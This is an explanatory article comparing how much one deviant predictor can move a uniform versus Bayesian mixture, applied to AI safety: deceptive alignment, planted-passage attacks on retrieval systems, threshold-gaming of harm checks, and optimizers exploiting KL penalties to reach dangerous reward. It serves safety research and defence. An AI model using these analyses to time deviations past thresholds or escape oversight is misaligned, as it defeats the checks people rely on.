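# How much one deviant member can move a mixture of predictors: uniform averaging and Bayesian reweighting compared

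## What is a mixture of predictors, and what is a deviant member?

A mixture of predictors is a single predictor whose probability for any event is a weighted average of the probabilities that several others give. People build mixtures because the average is often more accurate than the individual predictors, and the usual analysis assumes that every member aims for accuracy. Suppose an operator combines twenty predictors and one is deviant, meaning that it chooses its probabilities for the effects they will have. How far it can move the combined probability depends on how the operator sets the weights. Two standard rules, equal fixed weights and Bayesian updating, limit its influence in very different ways.

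### Members, weights and losses

Each predictor in the mixture is a *member*, and its *weight* is its share in the average. Weights are nonnegative and sum to one. If a member with weight 0.7 gives rain a probability of 0.9 and a member with weight 0.3 gives it 0.4, the mixture's probability of rain is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75.

*Log loss* scores a prediction as minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, in units called nats. A predictor that gave rain a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.105 nats if it rains and 2.303 nats if it stays dry. The probabilities of successive events multiply, so their log losses add. If a predictor gives probability zero to something that then happens, its loss is infinite.

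*KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler) is the expected extra log loss from predicting with one distribution when the data come from another. For example, a predictor that gives heads 0.9 on every toss of a fair coin loses 1.204 nats a toss on average. A predictor that gives 0.5 loses 0.693, so the first predictor's divergence is 0.511 nats a toss. In a mixture, the second predictor would be a *true member*, meaning that its probabilities are those of the process that produces the data. A mixture may have no true member. For that case, *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010) uses the KL divergence between the data-generating process and the best model in the mixture to bound the mixture's error.

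### Two ways to set the weights

*Uniform averaging* gives each of N members the weight 1/N and never changes it:

p(x) = (1/N) Σᵢ pᵢ(x)

Here pᵢ(x) is member i's probability for the event x. The weights don't depend on past accuracy, so a member that has been wrong a hundred times in a row counts as much as one that has never been wrong.

*Bayesian reweighting* starts from prior weights wᵢ and revises them as data arrive. The members of such a mixture usually go by the name of hypotheses, since each is a candidate explanation of the data. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, illustrate the idea with poker. Each hand that the opponent might hold is a hypothesis, and each implies some chance of winning: a player with three aces has about three chances in four if the opponent holds four diamonds with one card to come. The player's overall estimate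 averages these chances in proportion to how far he believes in each hand. After data D the weights become

wᵢ(D) = wᵢ pᵢ(D) / Σⱼ wⱼ pⱼ(D)

where pᵢ(D) is the probability that member i gave to the whole of D in advance. The numerator does the work, and the denominator only rescales the weights so that they sum to one again. The mixture then predicts the next observation with the new weights:

p(x | D) = Σᵢ wᵢ(D) pᵢ(x | D)

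A coin-toss example with two members shows how uniform averaging and Bayesian reweighting differ. Member A assigns heads a probability of 0.9 on every toss, member B assigns it 0.1, and each starts with weight 0.5. Under both rules, the mixture's probability of heads on the first toss is 0.5. If that toss lands heads, Bayesian reweighting raises A's weight to 0.9 and lowers B's to 0.1, so the probability of heads on the next toss becomes 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Under uniform averaging, it stays at 0.5.

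"Equal fixed weights" does not fully specify a rule, because the weights can apply to whole sequences or to each prediction separately. A gives two heads in a row a probability of 0.81, and B gives 0.01. Averaging these whole-sequence probabilities gives 0.41. Bayesian reweighting gives the same answer (0.5 × 0.82), and Veness and colleagues show that the two forms always agree. Averaging toss by toss gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Similarly, an operator who picks a language model at random and lets it write a complete answer is averaging over whole answers, while one who averages the models' probabilities at every word is averaging each prediction separately. In what follows, uniform averaging means averaging each prediction as it is made.

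### Equal predictions leave the ratio of weights alone

Divide one member's new weight by another's and the denominator cancels:

wᵢ(D) / wⱼ(D) = (wᵢ / wⱼ) × (pᵢ(D) / pⱼ(D))

If the two members gave the data equal probability, the last factor is 1 and the ratio of their weights doesn't change, though the weights themselves can. Suppose twenty members start with a weight of 0.05 each, and two of them give the data a probability of 0.8 while the other eighteen give it 0.2. The weights of those two rise to about 0.154 each, and the rest fall to about 0.038 each. The two leading weights stay equal however much more data arrives, as long as both members give it the same probability.

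Member i assigns the data D a probability pᵢ(D) equal to e raised to minus its total log loss. Two members with the same total loss therefore assign D the same probability, even if they incur their losses at different steps.

The multiplicative weights rule, common in the theory of learning from expert advice, is closely related to the Bayesian rule and behaves the same way. It multiplies an expert's weight by a fixed factor ε, between 0 and 1, each time the expert is wrong. Etesami, Kiyavash and colleagues (2020) note in *Optimal Adversarial Policies in the Multiplicative Learning System with a Malicious Expert* that with two experts, the relative weights change only in rounds where the experts disagree. The weights change exactly as they would under Bayes' rule if each expert's yes-or-no prediction were treated as a probability of 1/(1 + ε) on the outcome it names. Results about one rule's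 weights therefore also apply to the other's, though the forecasts built from those weights can differ.

Nothing in either formula refers to why a member gave the probability it gave.

### Starting weights that favour short descriptions

Bayes' rule does not determine the prior weights. With a finite number N of hypotheses and no reason to prefer any, the natural choice is to give each a weight of 1/N. Rathmanner and Hutter point out that equal weights are impossible with infinitely many hypotheses, because each weight would be zero.

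The usual alternative in this theory is to write every hypothesis as a binary computer program and give it a weight of about 2 to the minus its length in bits. A 10-bit program gets 1/1,024 and a 20-bit program gets roughly one in a million. These weights match the chance of producing a program by tossing a coin for each bit, which is exactly 2⁻¹⁰ for a particular 10-bit program. The same ratio comes from counting strings. Among all 20-bit strings, 1,024 begin with a given 10-bit program and only one is a given 20-bit program, so treating all the strings as equally likely favours the shorter program by a factor of 1,024. The weights add up to no more than one, provided that no program is the beginning of another. Each extra bit is equivalent to 0.693 nats of additional log loss, which a longer hypothesis has to make up by predicting better.

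Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, sets this prior's weights by the length of the shortest program for each hypothesis, its Kolmogorov complexity, which no algorithm can compute in general. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, offer a more practical version that admits only programs running in linear time and weights each by its own length. In both versions, the weights depend on the programming language. Hutter argues that changing the language shifts program lengths by at most a constant, which he takes to be modest for natural choices of language. But a shift of 20 bits changes a weight by a factor of about a million, and Cohen and colleagues concede that there are no clear criteria for choosing a language. The prior therefore clearly favors very short programs over very long ones, but its ranking of programs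 of similar length can depend on the language. The malign prior argument, which holds that some fairly short programs would have goals of their own, starts from this prior.

### Honest error and deliberate error

An *honest member* reports its best estimate, which may still be bad because it rests on a poor model or too little data, and may be wrong in the same direction every time. A *deviant member* chooses at least some of its outputs for their effect rather than their accuracy. The distinction depends on how a member chooses its outputs, so a deviant member can have a much better record than an honest one.

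The smallest formal version has two experts, one honest and one malicious. *Malicious Experts versus the multiplicative weights algorithm in online prediction* (Bayraktar, Poor and Zhang, 2020) extends a model of this kind studied by Etesami and colleagues. The honest expert is right with a fixed probability μ in every round, independently of earlier rounds. The malicious expert knows the true outcome and decides whether to state it or to lie. With μ = 0.9, the honest expert makes about ten mistakes in a hundred rounds, at random times. A malicious expert could make ten mistakes too, but time them to do the most damage, so counting errors would not distinguish the two.

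That malicious expert tries to maximize the forecaster's total loss. A deviant member in the wider sense may have a narrower goal, such as securing one approval or one purchase, and may have every reason to make its other predictions accurate. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) makes a similar distinction, holding that a predictor's errors matter when they form the coordinated pattern that a particular harm would need. The paper argues that few predictors with a given amount of error would show such a pattern.

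Even so, most of the formal work lets the deviant member choose any output at any time. One reason is that nobody knows in advance what its goal would be, and a bound that holds for every output holds for every goal. For example, in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) allow the models outside a safe group to be arbitrary, whether harmless or hostile. They prove their guarantee for every possible set of unsafe outputs, so they never have to specify which outputs are unsafe.

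The other reason is that a deviant member can do more damage if it can adapt to events, which an analysis that ruled out adaptation would miss. Bayraktar and colleagues compare a malicious expert that must plan all its truths and lies beforehand with one that can adapt, both starting with the same weight as the honest expert. In the long run, the first can cause the forecaster an average loss of at most 1 − μ per round, which equals the loss from following the honest expert alone. The second can always cause a larger loss, though never more than 1 − μ². For μ = 0.9, the most the first expert can cause is 0.10, while the most the second can cause is between 0.10 and 0.19.

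The assumption is pessimistic, and Etesami and colleagues say they chose the most adverse case. A real deviant member might not know the truth, or might act at the wrong time. Limits derived for the worst case still apply to it, but they are poor estimates of the harm to expect. The model also restricts the deviant member, which must output a probability between 0 and 1 and cannot change the other members' outputs or the rule that combines them.

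### Why the question arises for AI

Developers train a neural network by specifying an objective and running an algorithm that searches for parameters that score well on it. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) argued in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* that this search may find a network that itself pursues an objective, which may differ from the one the developers specified. In their toy example, an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red may learn either to reach doors or to reach red things. An agent with either objective would score the same in those mazes, but not in mazes where the doors are blue.

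The maze is another example of equal prediction. Two candidates that fit the training data equally well keep the odds they had before training, and more data of the same kind will not change those odds. Hubinger and colleagues also describe a more worrying variant, deceptive alignment, in which the network models the training objective well enough to satisfy it as a means to some other end. Their argument was theoretical and described what training could produce.

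One proposed protection against an unsafe model is to combine several models. Kalai and colleagues suggest that it may be more realistic to expect some fraction of independently developed models to be safe than to certify any single one, much as engineers rely on replicated servers without knowing which will fail. They also warn that a plain mixture offers only weak protection. In their test with three image sources, one of which hid a credit card number in its pictures, sampling from the uniform mixture releases a doctored picture a third of the time. A related question arises for the Scientist AI proposal, under which developers would train one network to approximate a Bayesian posterior, which is the reweighted mixture.

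### The running example

Twenty members each start with a weight of 0.05. Nineteen are honest, with varying skill, and one is deviant, but the operator does not know which one. Each round, all twenty give a probability for a yes-or-no event, the operator releases the mixture's probability, and then everyone learns the outcome.

The two rules give the same prediction on the first round because they start with the same weights. Their predictions can differ only after an outcome to which the members gave different probabilities. Under uniform averaging, the deviant member's weight stays at 0.05. Under Bayesian reweighting, its weight depends on the probabilities it gave to past outcomes. If it copies one honest member's predictions exactly from the first round, the two have equal weights for as long as it keeps copying.

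## How far can one member move a uniform average?

Under uniform averaging, the deviant member can change the mixture's probability of any event by at most its fixed weight, which is 0.05 in the running example.

### The bound and its proof

Suppose that member j, if it were honest, would give an event the probability pⱼ, and that it gives q instead. The weights and the other members' outputs stay as they were. The mixture's probability is the sum of the terms wᵢpᵢ, and only one term changes, from wⱼpⱼ to wⱼq. Therefore

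new probability − old probability = wⱼ(q − pⱼ)

Since q and pⱼ both lie between 0 and 1, they differ by at most 1, so the shift is at most wⱼ in either direction. With N equal weights, this limit is 1/N.

The shift reaches the cap only if pⱼ and q are 0 and 1, in either order. A member with weight 0.05 whose honest answer is 0.4 can raise the mixture by at most 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03 and lower it by at most 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02. Elkin and Pettigrew's *Opinion Pooling* (2024) begins with three epidemiologists who think it 20%, 60% and 70% likely that polio will be gone by 2030. Elkin and Pettigrew call this kind of weighted averaging linear pooling. The epidemiologists' equal-weight average is 50%. If the third switched from 70% to 100%, the average would rise to 60%, and if she switched to 0%, it would fall to about 27%. The difference between those two averages is one third, which equals her weight.

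The bound can be understood in terms of sampling. To draw from a mixture, an operator can pick a member at random, in proportion to the weights, and release that member's answer. The deviant member's choices then matter only when the operator picks it, which happens with probability wⱼ. In the image test of Kalai and colleagues, the two ordinary sources had practically no chance of encoding the 67-bit card number by accident, so the one-third chance of a doctored picture is the adversarial source's weight.

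The proof doesn't depend on how the deviant member computes q, so the cap of 0.05 holds even if the member has access to the outcome in advance and to the other nineteen outputs. It can use this information to select when to shift the average and in which direction, but not to exceed the cap.

### Small probabilities can rise many times over

An operator rarely knows what a deviant member would have said if it were honest, so the other members' average is a more practical baseline. Call that average m, with the others' weights rescaled to sum to one, and call the deviant member's weight w. The mixture's probability is then

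(1 − w)m + wq

As q goes from 0 to 1, this rises from (1 − w)m to (1 − w)m + w. In the running example, w is 0.05, which gives the following limits.

| Average of the other nineteen | Lowest the mixture can go | Highest the mixture can go | Highest as a multiple of the others' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.475 | 0.525 | 1.05 |
| 0.30 | 0.285 | 0.335 | 1.12 |
| 0.01 | 0.0095 | 0.0595 | 5.95 |
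| 0.001 | 0.00095 | 0.05095 | 51 |
| 0.000001 | 0.00000095 | 0.05000095 | 50,001 |

If the other nineteen average 0.30, the deviant member can bring the mixture down only to 0.285. If they average 0.001, it can bring the mixture up to about 0.051, roughly fifty times as high. The interval is 0.05 wide in every row, but the ratios differ greatly. By assigning probability 0, a member removes only its own contribution, so the mixture never falls below 0.95 times the others' average, m. By assigning probability 1, it adds its full weight, w = 0.05, however small m is, so the ratio of the mixture to m, (1 − w) + w/m, grows without limit as m shrinks.

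The lower limit also caps the damage to the mixture's log loss. If the deviant member gives zero to something that then happens, its own loss is infinite, but the mixture's loss exceeds that of the others' average by only −ln 0.95, or 0.051 nats. (Averaging the logarithms of the probabilities would remove this protection, because a single zero would then force the combined probability to zero.)

Raising an event's probability lowers its complement's by the same amount, but the relative change is larger for whichever probability is smaller. Suppose the other nineteen members give a valve a 0.999 chance of holding. The deviant member can lower the average to about 0.949, a fall of 5%, which multiplies the probability of failure by about 51. Whether this causes harm depends on how the operator uses the estimate.

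A second experiment by Kalai and colleagues shows that the multiple depends on how rare the event is. They drew 64-bit strings from two safe sources close to uniform and a third that always planted a secret of between 1 and 16 bits. A uniform source produces a given one-bit secret half the time, so under plain averaging the planting source would raise the secret's probability only from about 1/2 to about 2/3. A uniform source produces a given 16-bit secret about once in 65,536 draws, and plain averaging would raise that probability to about 1/3, more than 20,000 times higher.

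### Total variation distance

The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event:

TV(P, Q) = max over events A of |P(A) − Q(A)|

Suppose one forecaster gives rain 0.5, snow 0.3 and dry weather 0.2, and another gives 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. The largest difference between their probabilities is 0.2, for dry weather, so the distance between the two distributions is 0.2. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never put probability on the same outcome.

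The identity behind the weight bound holds for every event, so it also holds for the event with the largest difference. Replacing member j's distribution pⱼ by q therefore moves the whole mixture by

TV(old mixture, new mixture) = wⱼ TV(pⱼ, q) ≤ wⱼ

The cap applies to the combined probability of any set of outcomes, even if a deviant member spreads its influence over many of them. For example, a language model gives a probability to each of tens of thousands of possible next words. If the deviant member favors a hundred of those words, their combined probability in the average can rise by at most 0.05, because "the next word is one of these hundred" is itself an event.

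A deviant member that stays close to the honest members can move the mixture even less. *Bayesian Networks, Total Variation and Robustness* (2018) gives a general inequality in which the distance between two mixtures is at most the average distance between their members, taken over all pairs with one member from each mixture and weighting each pair by the product of its members' weights. So if the deviant member is within 0.1 of each honest member, it is also within 0.1 of their average. With a weight of 0.05, it then moves the full mixture at most 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 away from that average.

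### Expected values

Operators often want an expected value instead of the probability of a single event. Let f be a quantity that lies between a and b. The mixture's expectation of f is the weighted average of the members' expectations, so replacing pⱼ with q changes it by wⱼ times the difference between their expectations of f. Both expectations lie between a and b, so the shift is at most wⱼ(b − a). If a delivery takes between 0 and 30 days, one of twenty equally weighted members can move the expected time by at most a day and a half. The same bound applies to harm measured on a scale from 0 to 1. Kalai and colleagues state their guarantee for a set of unsafe outputs, but note that it extends to bounded measures of this kind.

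The narrower the range of possible values, the more useful the cap. Elkin and Pettigrew pool probabilities rather than estimates of quantities. For a quantity such as the distance from Bristol to Rotterdam, they suggest pooling the probabilities of the possible distances and then taking the expectation. No two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart, so one member in twenty could shift that expectation by up to 1,000 km, roughly twice the true distance.

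If a quantity has no upper limit, one member can raise the mixture's expectation of it by any amount, even though that member's effect on any probability is still capped. Suppose the deviant member assigns probability 0.001 to a cost of $1 billion. This adds only 0.00005 to the mixture's probability of that cost, but it adds $50,000 to the expected cost. A larger cost at the same probability would add more.

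### Several deviant members

If k members deviate together, the mixture shifts by the sum of wⱼ(qⱼ − pⱼ) over those members. The size of this shift is at most the sum of their weights, which is k/N when the weights are equal. Three colluding members out of twenty can therefore move any probability by at most 0.15. If the other seventeen assign an event an average probability of 0.001, the three can raise the mixture's probability to about 0.151. Raising it past one half would take ten colluding members.

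Coordinated members can push in the same direction at the same moment, but their combined influence is still limited to the sum of their weights. Members that share a flaw can move the mixture just as far without communicating, so k depends on how the operator obtained the members. Kalai and colleagues note that an attacker who wants several language models to respond to a hidden trigger has to plant it in each one, whereas some prompts that defeat safety training work on many models at once, including models from different developers. Such a prompt could make most of a mixture's members deviate at the same time.

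How an ensemble is built affects how many of its members might share a flaw. Mattei's *Ensembles in machine learning* describes two methods that can average their members' outputs. A deep ensemble trains the same network several times from different random starting points. Monte Carlo dropout trains one network and creates the members by switching off different random parts of it. Because all the dropout members come from one training run, a goal the network acquired in training could appear in most or all of them, and the cap would then be close to 1. Separate training runs give more protection, though runs on the same data may still share a flaw.

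### What the proof assumes

The bound requires the operator to fix the weights without regard to the outputs being averaged. If the operator gives more weight to members that sound confident, the deviant member can raise its own weight by answering 0 or 1. Bayesian reweighting fixes the weights before each new prediction arrives, so the bound still holds with the member's current weight in place of 1/N. That weight may be far above 0.05.

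The 1/N cap also requires that members cannot change one another's outputs. Suppose that, in a mixture of twenty, the deviant member forecasts 1 and the other members start at 0.001, but each moves a tenth of the way towards the deviant forecast before submitting its own. The honest members end up at about 0.101 and the mixture at about 0.146, so the deviant member's influence is nearly three times its weight of 0.05. Carvalho and Larson (2012), in *A Consensual Linear Opinion Pool*, propose a method that works as if experts kept revising their opinions in this way, each giving more weight to peers with opinions closer to their own. Such a method may produce better forecasts from honest experts, but the 1/N cap no longer applies.

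*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes RobustRAG, a language-model system built around this separation. Many systems answer a question by fetching passages from the web and giving them all to a language model, so a single planted passage can determine the answer. RobustRAG instead divides the passages into groups and runs the model on each group separately. In one version, it adds up the resulting probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word). Each group contributes between 0 and 1 to any token's total, so one corrupted group can't change which token ranks first if the leader is ahead by more than 1.

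On a set of questions about recent news, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly when not under attack, against 69% for the ordinary system. For 38% of the questions, Xiang and colleagues could prove that the answer would stay correct whatever the planted passages contained. Their evaluation mostly assumed few corrupted passages, such as one in ten. The attacks they ran succeeded about 10% of the time, down from over 90%, so the provable figure is cautious. Separating the passages also limits how much information the model can use at once. Larger groups ease this limit but leave fewer groups, and with only one group a single planted passage can again control the answer.

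Even in RobustRAG, the separation lasts only one token. Every group continues from the same partial answer, so a corrupted group that changes one token also changes what the honest groups read next. Xiang and colleagues handle this by tracing the continuations an attacker could cause. In a twenty-member mixture that samples an answer word by word, the cap of 0.05 likewise applies to each word given the words before it. Over fourteen words, the chance that the deviant member has changed the text can reach 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 0.51. If the operator instead picks one member at random to write the whole answer, that chance is at most 0.05.

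Finally, the outputs have to be probabilities, which are bounded. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) studies a training setup in which many computers each estimate how a model's parameters should change, and a central server averages the estimates. These estimates are unbounded, and the paper proves that a single computer that behaves arbitrarily can make the average equal any value. It does this by reporting the total needed for that average minus the sum of the other reports. If nineteen computers report 2, the twentieth can make the average 100 by reporting 20 × 100 − 19 × 2 = 1,962. Its weight is still 0.05, but that doesn't limit its effect on the average, because the number it reports can be arbitrarily large.

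An operator can restore a cap by forcing every number into a fixed range before averaging, but this distorts honest members' numbers that fall outside the range. Probabilities already have a fixed range, 0 to 1, but it caps a member's influence only if the operator checks it. Without that check, a member that returned 7 as its "probability" would add 0.35 to the mixture.

### Huber's contamination model

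Statisticians have long used the same formula to study bad data. As *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (2024) recounts, Peter Huber proposed in 1964 that the data might come from the distribution

(1 − ε)P + εH

Here P is the distribution the statistician assumes (a normal distribution in Huber's paper), H is an arbitrary unknown distribution, and ε is the share of contamination. A mixture with one deviant member has exactly this form, where P is the average of the honest members, H is the deviant member's output, and ε is that member's weight.

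Results about contamination therefore apply to uniform averages. *An Imprecise SHAP as a Tool for Explaining the Class Probability Distributions* (2021) gives the limits (1 − ε)p and (1 − ε)p + ε for an outcome with probability p under P, as in the table above. *A General Decision Theory for Huber's ε-Contamination Model* (2015) uses the fact that every contaminated distribution lies within total variation distance ε of P. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) shows that raising the share of contamination from ε₀ to ε, with H unchanged, moves the distribution by (ε − ε₀) TV(P, H). For example, if a second of twenty equal members becomes deviant and repeats the first one's output, and the honest average stays the same, the mixture moves by 0.05 times the total variation distance between that output and the honest average.

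Some distributions within total variation distance ε of P can't result from contamination. If P gives an event probability 0.03 and ε is 0.05, a distribution within that distance may give the event probability zero, but a contaminated one must give it at least 0.95 × 0.03 = 0.0285. An operator who knew only the total variation bound would therefore have to allow for a deviant member reducing the event's probability to zero. The contamination model is more precise because it retains the honest members' share of the mixture.

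In Huber's setting the contamination affects the observations. H can produce numbers of any size, so a statistician who averages the observations faces the same problem as the server of Blanchard and colleagues. An operator who averages probabilities avoids that problem and also sets ε directly through the weights. With twenty equally weighted members, ε is 0.05 for one deviant member and 0.15 for three, but the operator still has to judge how many deviant members to allow for.

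## When is a shift capped at the member's weight still harmful?

The cap limits how far a deviant member can move a probability, but the harm depends on how the operator uses that probability. A shift of 0.05 or less can change the result when a system compares the probability with a threshold, draws from it many times, or lets an optimizer search for outputs that score well.

### Decisions near a threshold

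Suppose a system blocks any action whose estimated probability of harm is above 0.01. The other nineteen members average 0.0102, so on their estimate the system would block the action. If the deviant member reports zero, the mixture falls by only 0.0005, to 0.95 × 0.0102 = 0.0097, and the action goes ahead.

It can do this only in a narrow band of cases. By reporting zero, it multiplies the others' average m by 1 − w, so with a threshold t it gets an action through if

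t < m ≤ t / (1 − w)

With a threshold of t = 0.01 and a member weight of w = 0.05, the deviant member can get an action wrongly allowed only if the others put the action's risk between 0.01 and about 0.0105. If they put it at 0.011, the system blocks the action whatever the deviant member reports. Three colluding members would raise the upper limit to about 0.0118. A member can raise a small probability much further than it can lower it, so the deviant member can block any action by reporting 1, which brings the mixture to at least 0.05.

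Similarly, if the operator picks the likelier of two answers, the deviant member can reverse the choice whenever the other members' average probabilities for the two differ by less than w/(1 − w), or about 0.053.

Errors this close to the threshold do little net harm only if the deviant member can't tell the harmful cases from the rest. Suppose the operator chose a threshold of 0.01 because the benefit of an action is worth a hundredth of the harm it might do. If the others' estimates are accurate, letting through 10,000 actions with a risk of 0.0102 causes about 102 harms and brings benefits that offset 100 of them, a net loss of 2. But a deviant member that knows which actions will go wrong could let through only those 102. Their benefits would offset only about 1 harm, leaving a net loss of about 101.

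The band also matters more if something is searching for cases inside it. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) studies systems that draw N candidate outputs, discard those that fail a learned safety check, and release the remaining candidate with the highest learned reward. "Safety hacking", in the paper, means releasing an output that passes the learned check but violates the true constraint. If one candidate in a hundred is harmful and lies in the deviant member's band, a batch of 100 contains at least one such candidate with probability 0.63. If harmful candidates also tend to earn the highest reward, the system will usually pick one of them.

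### One draw or a hundred

When the system drew a member separately for each word, the deviant member had about an even chance of affecting a fourteen-word answer. If a system draws a member separately for each of 100 steps, the chance that the deviant member supplies at least one step is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.994, but the chance stays at 0.05 if the system draws one member to produce the whole sequence.

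Malinin and Gales (2020) note in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* that it isn't clear in advance whether the whole-sequence mixture (an "expectation of products") or the step-by-step one (a "product of expectations") predicts better, so accuracy alone may not be enough to choose between them.

The deviant member supplies five steps in a hundred on average under both schemes. Uniform averaging spreads those steps across almost every sequence, while Bayesian reweighting puts them all in one sequence out of twenty. Which scheme is more dangerous depends on how many deviant steps within a sequence the harm requires.

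| Deviant steps needed, out of 100 | Separate draw at each step | One draw for the sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.994 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.963 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.564 | 0.05 |
| 9 | 0.063 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.028 | 0.05 |
| 10 in a row | below 10⁻¹¹ | 0.05 |

Whole-sequence sampling is much safer if a single bad step, such as deleting a backup, is enough to cause the harm. It is worse if the harm requires a long plan that only the deviant member would carry out. But the table counts only the steps that the deviant member supplies. As in RobustRAG, one planted line can also change what the honest members write next, and then the first row applies.

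Even with only one draw per sequence, the risk grows with the number of sequences. An operator who runs 100 sequences, each with a fresh draw, again has a 0.994 chance of drawing the deviant member at least once. To keep that chance below 1%, the deviant member's weight would have to be about 0.0001, which means a mixture of roughly 10,000 equally weighted members. Kalai and colleagues likewise prove guarantees for their own combining rule for only one prompt at a time, and they warn that repeated calls can accumulate leaked information.

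A whole-sequence mixture can also generate its output one step at a time if it updates the members' weights on its own text by Bayesian reweighting. Suppose the deviant member starts with a weight of 0.05 and gives some word a probability of 1, while the honest members give it 0.001. Once that word appears, the deviant member's weight rises to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.00095), or 0.98, and it determines nearly all of the text that follows. By chance, this happens in about one in twenty sequences. An optimizer that benefits from the deviant member's text can make it happen every time by choosing that word.

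### The cost of selecting one member

Developers often fine-tune language models with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that its outputs earn a higher numerical reward. The reward rarely captures everything they want, so they also penalize the tuned model's KL divergence from a *base policy*, usually the original predictive model. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, which for a language model are words. If the base policy is a mixture, an optimizer could raise its reward by copying whichever member scores best, and the penalty for doing so has a simple upper limit.

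Write M for the mixture. For every sequence x,

M(x) = Σᵢ wᵢpᵢ(x) ≥ wⱼpⱼ(x)

because the terms left out are never negative. The ratio pⱼ(x)/M(x) is therefore at most 1/wⱼ. Taking logarithms and averaging over the sequences that member j produces gives

KL(pⱼ ‖ M) ≤ ln(1/wⱼ)

If member j has a weight of 0.05, a policy that copies it fully has a KL divergence from the mixture of at most ln 20, or about 3.0 nats. The divergence reaches that limit if the other members never produce the sequences that member j does, and it is lower if they sometimes do. A policy that copies member j only partially, raising its share of the output from 5% to 50%, has a divergence of at most 0.83 nats.

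In a whole-sequence mixture, copying the deviant member produces at most 3.0 nats of divergence over the entire sequence, however long it is. In a step-by-step mixture, the same limit applies to each step separately. *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (2026) states that the divergence over a whole trajectory equals the expected sum of the divergences at each step. Copying a deviant member that always disagrees with the others could therefore produce up to 300 nats of divergence over 100 steps, and an optimizer limited to 20 nats could copy it for only six steps at 3.0 nats each. Step-by-step averaging thus does better against an optimizer, although it does worse against a single bad draw. The advantage disappears if the deviant member differs from the others at only one step, since the divergence is then at most 3.0 nats under both schemes.

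With a penalty instead of a fixed budget, the optimizer effectively reweights the members. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the standard result that the best policy for reward R minus β times the divergence is the base policy multiplied by exp(R/β) and rescaled. For a mixture over whole sequences, this multiplies each member's weight by the average of exp(R/β) over its outputs, much as Bayes' rule multiplies it by the probability that member gave the data. Suppose the deviant member's outputs all earn a reward of 1 and the other members' outputs all earn 0.5. The deviant member's weight then rises from 0.05 to 0.08 with β = 1, to 0.89 with β = 0.1, and to 0.999 with β = 0.05. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes more generally that when β is small enough, any advantage in reward outweighs closeness to the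 base model.

An operator who draws N answers and keeps the best-scoring one is also optimizing, even without training. An answer can win only if it turns up among the N draws, which happens with at most N times its original probability, so the divergence from the mixture is at most ln N, or 3.0 nats for N = 20. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) supports the same limit for a softer version, which picks among the draws at random but favors higher scores. If the operator keeps the best of 20 and the scorer ranks the deviant member's answers highest, that member's chance of supplying the released answer rises from 0.05 to 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 0.64. Softer selection can help. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) finds that when the scorer is inaccurate, the best strength of selection for a given N balances gaining reward against exploiting the scorer's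 errors.

A limit on divergence also does not distinguish between the members an optimizer might copy. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes it as controlling "how far" a policy moves and penalizing all deviations uniformly. If an honest member and a deviant one have equal weights, the maximum penalty for copying either is the same.

### Members that change their behavior after an event

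Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, show that a similar upper bound on divergence holds in a Bayesian mixture even when nobody has added a deviant member. Their base policy, which predicts what trusted humans would do next, is a mixture over all computable predictors, weighted by program length as described earlier. An agent then maximizes some utility function while keeping its divergence from this mixture within a budget over its lifetime. Cohen and colleagues assume that near-maximal utility is dangerous, since an agent might achieve it by seizing control of its own reward, and ask whether the budget prevents the agent from reaching it.

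Their theorem concerns an event E that happens for the first time at time t. For any expected utility v below the best attainable, there is a policy that achieves more than v from then on and whose divergence from the mixture is at most

d + K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ) bits

where K is the length of the shortest program that computes something. U is the utility function, ξ is the probability the mixture gave to the history so far, and d is a constant that covers some routine code.

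The proof constructs the members that the optimizer will exploit:

1. Take any program in the mixture and add an instruction: behave as before until E happens, then switch to a policy that achieves more than v. The mixture contains every program, so it already contains this one.
2. The extra code takes at most Δ bits, where Δ is the sum above. The altered program's prior weight is therefore at least 2⁻ᐃ times the original's.
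3. Until E happens, the two programs make identical predictions, so no amount of data changes the ratio of their weights.
4. Every program has such a twin, so when E happens the twins together hold at least 2⁻ᐃ of the total weight. Copying the policy they all switch to costs at most Δ bits, by the argument that gave ln(1/wⱼ).

If the extra code took 100 bits, the penalty would be about 69 nats, whether the agent then acted for ten steps or ten million. The penalty also doesn't depend on how much human behavior the mixture has observed. Some simple events happen for the first time as more data arrives, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Reaching a particular time step counts as an event, and some very large numbers have very short descriptions. The agent can imitate the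 mixture without penalty until such an event occurs.

Even if an imitator is close to a trusted human in KL divergence, an agent close to the imitator can be far from the human. Suppose the human never takes some action, and the imitator gives it a probability of 0.001. The human's divergence from the imitator can be only about 0.001 nats. An agent that matches the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the human, because the agent sometimes takes an action the human never takes.

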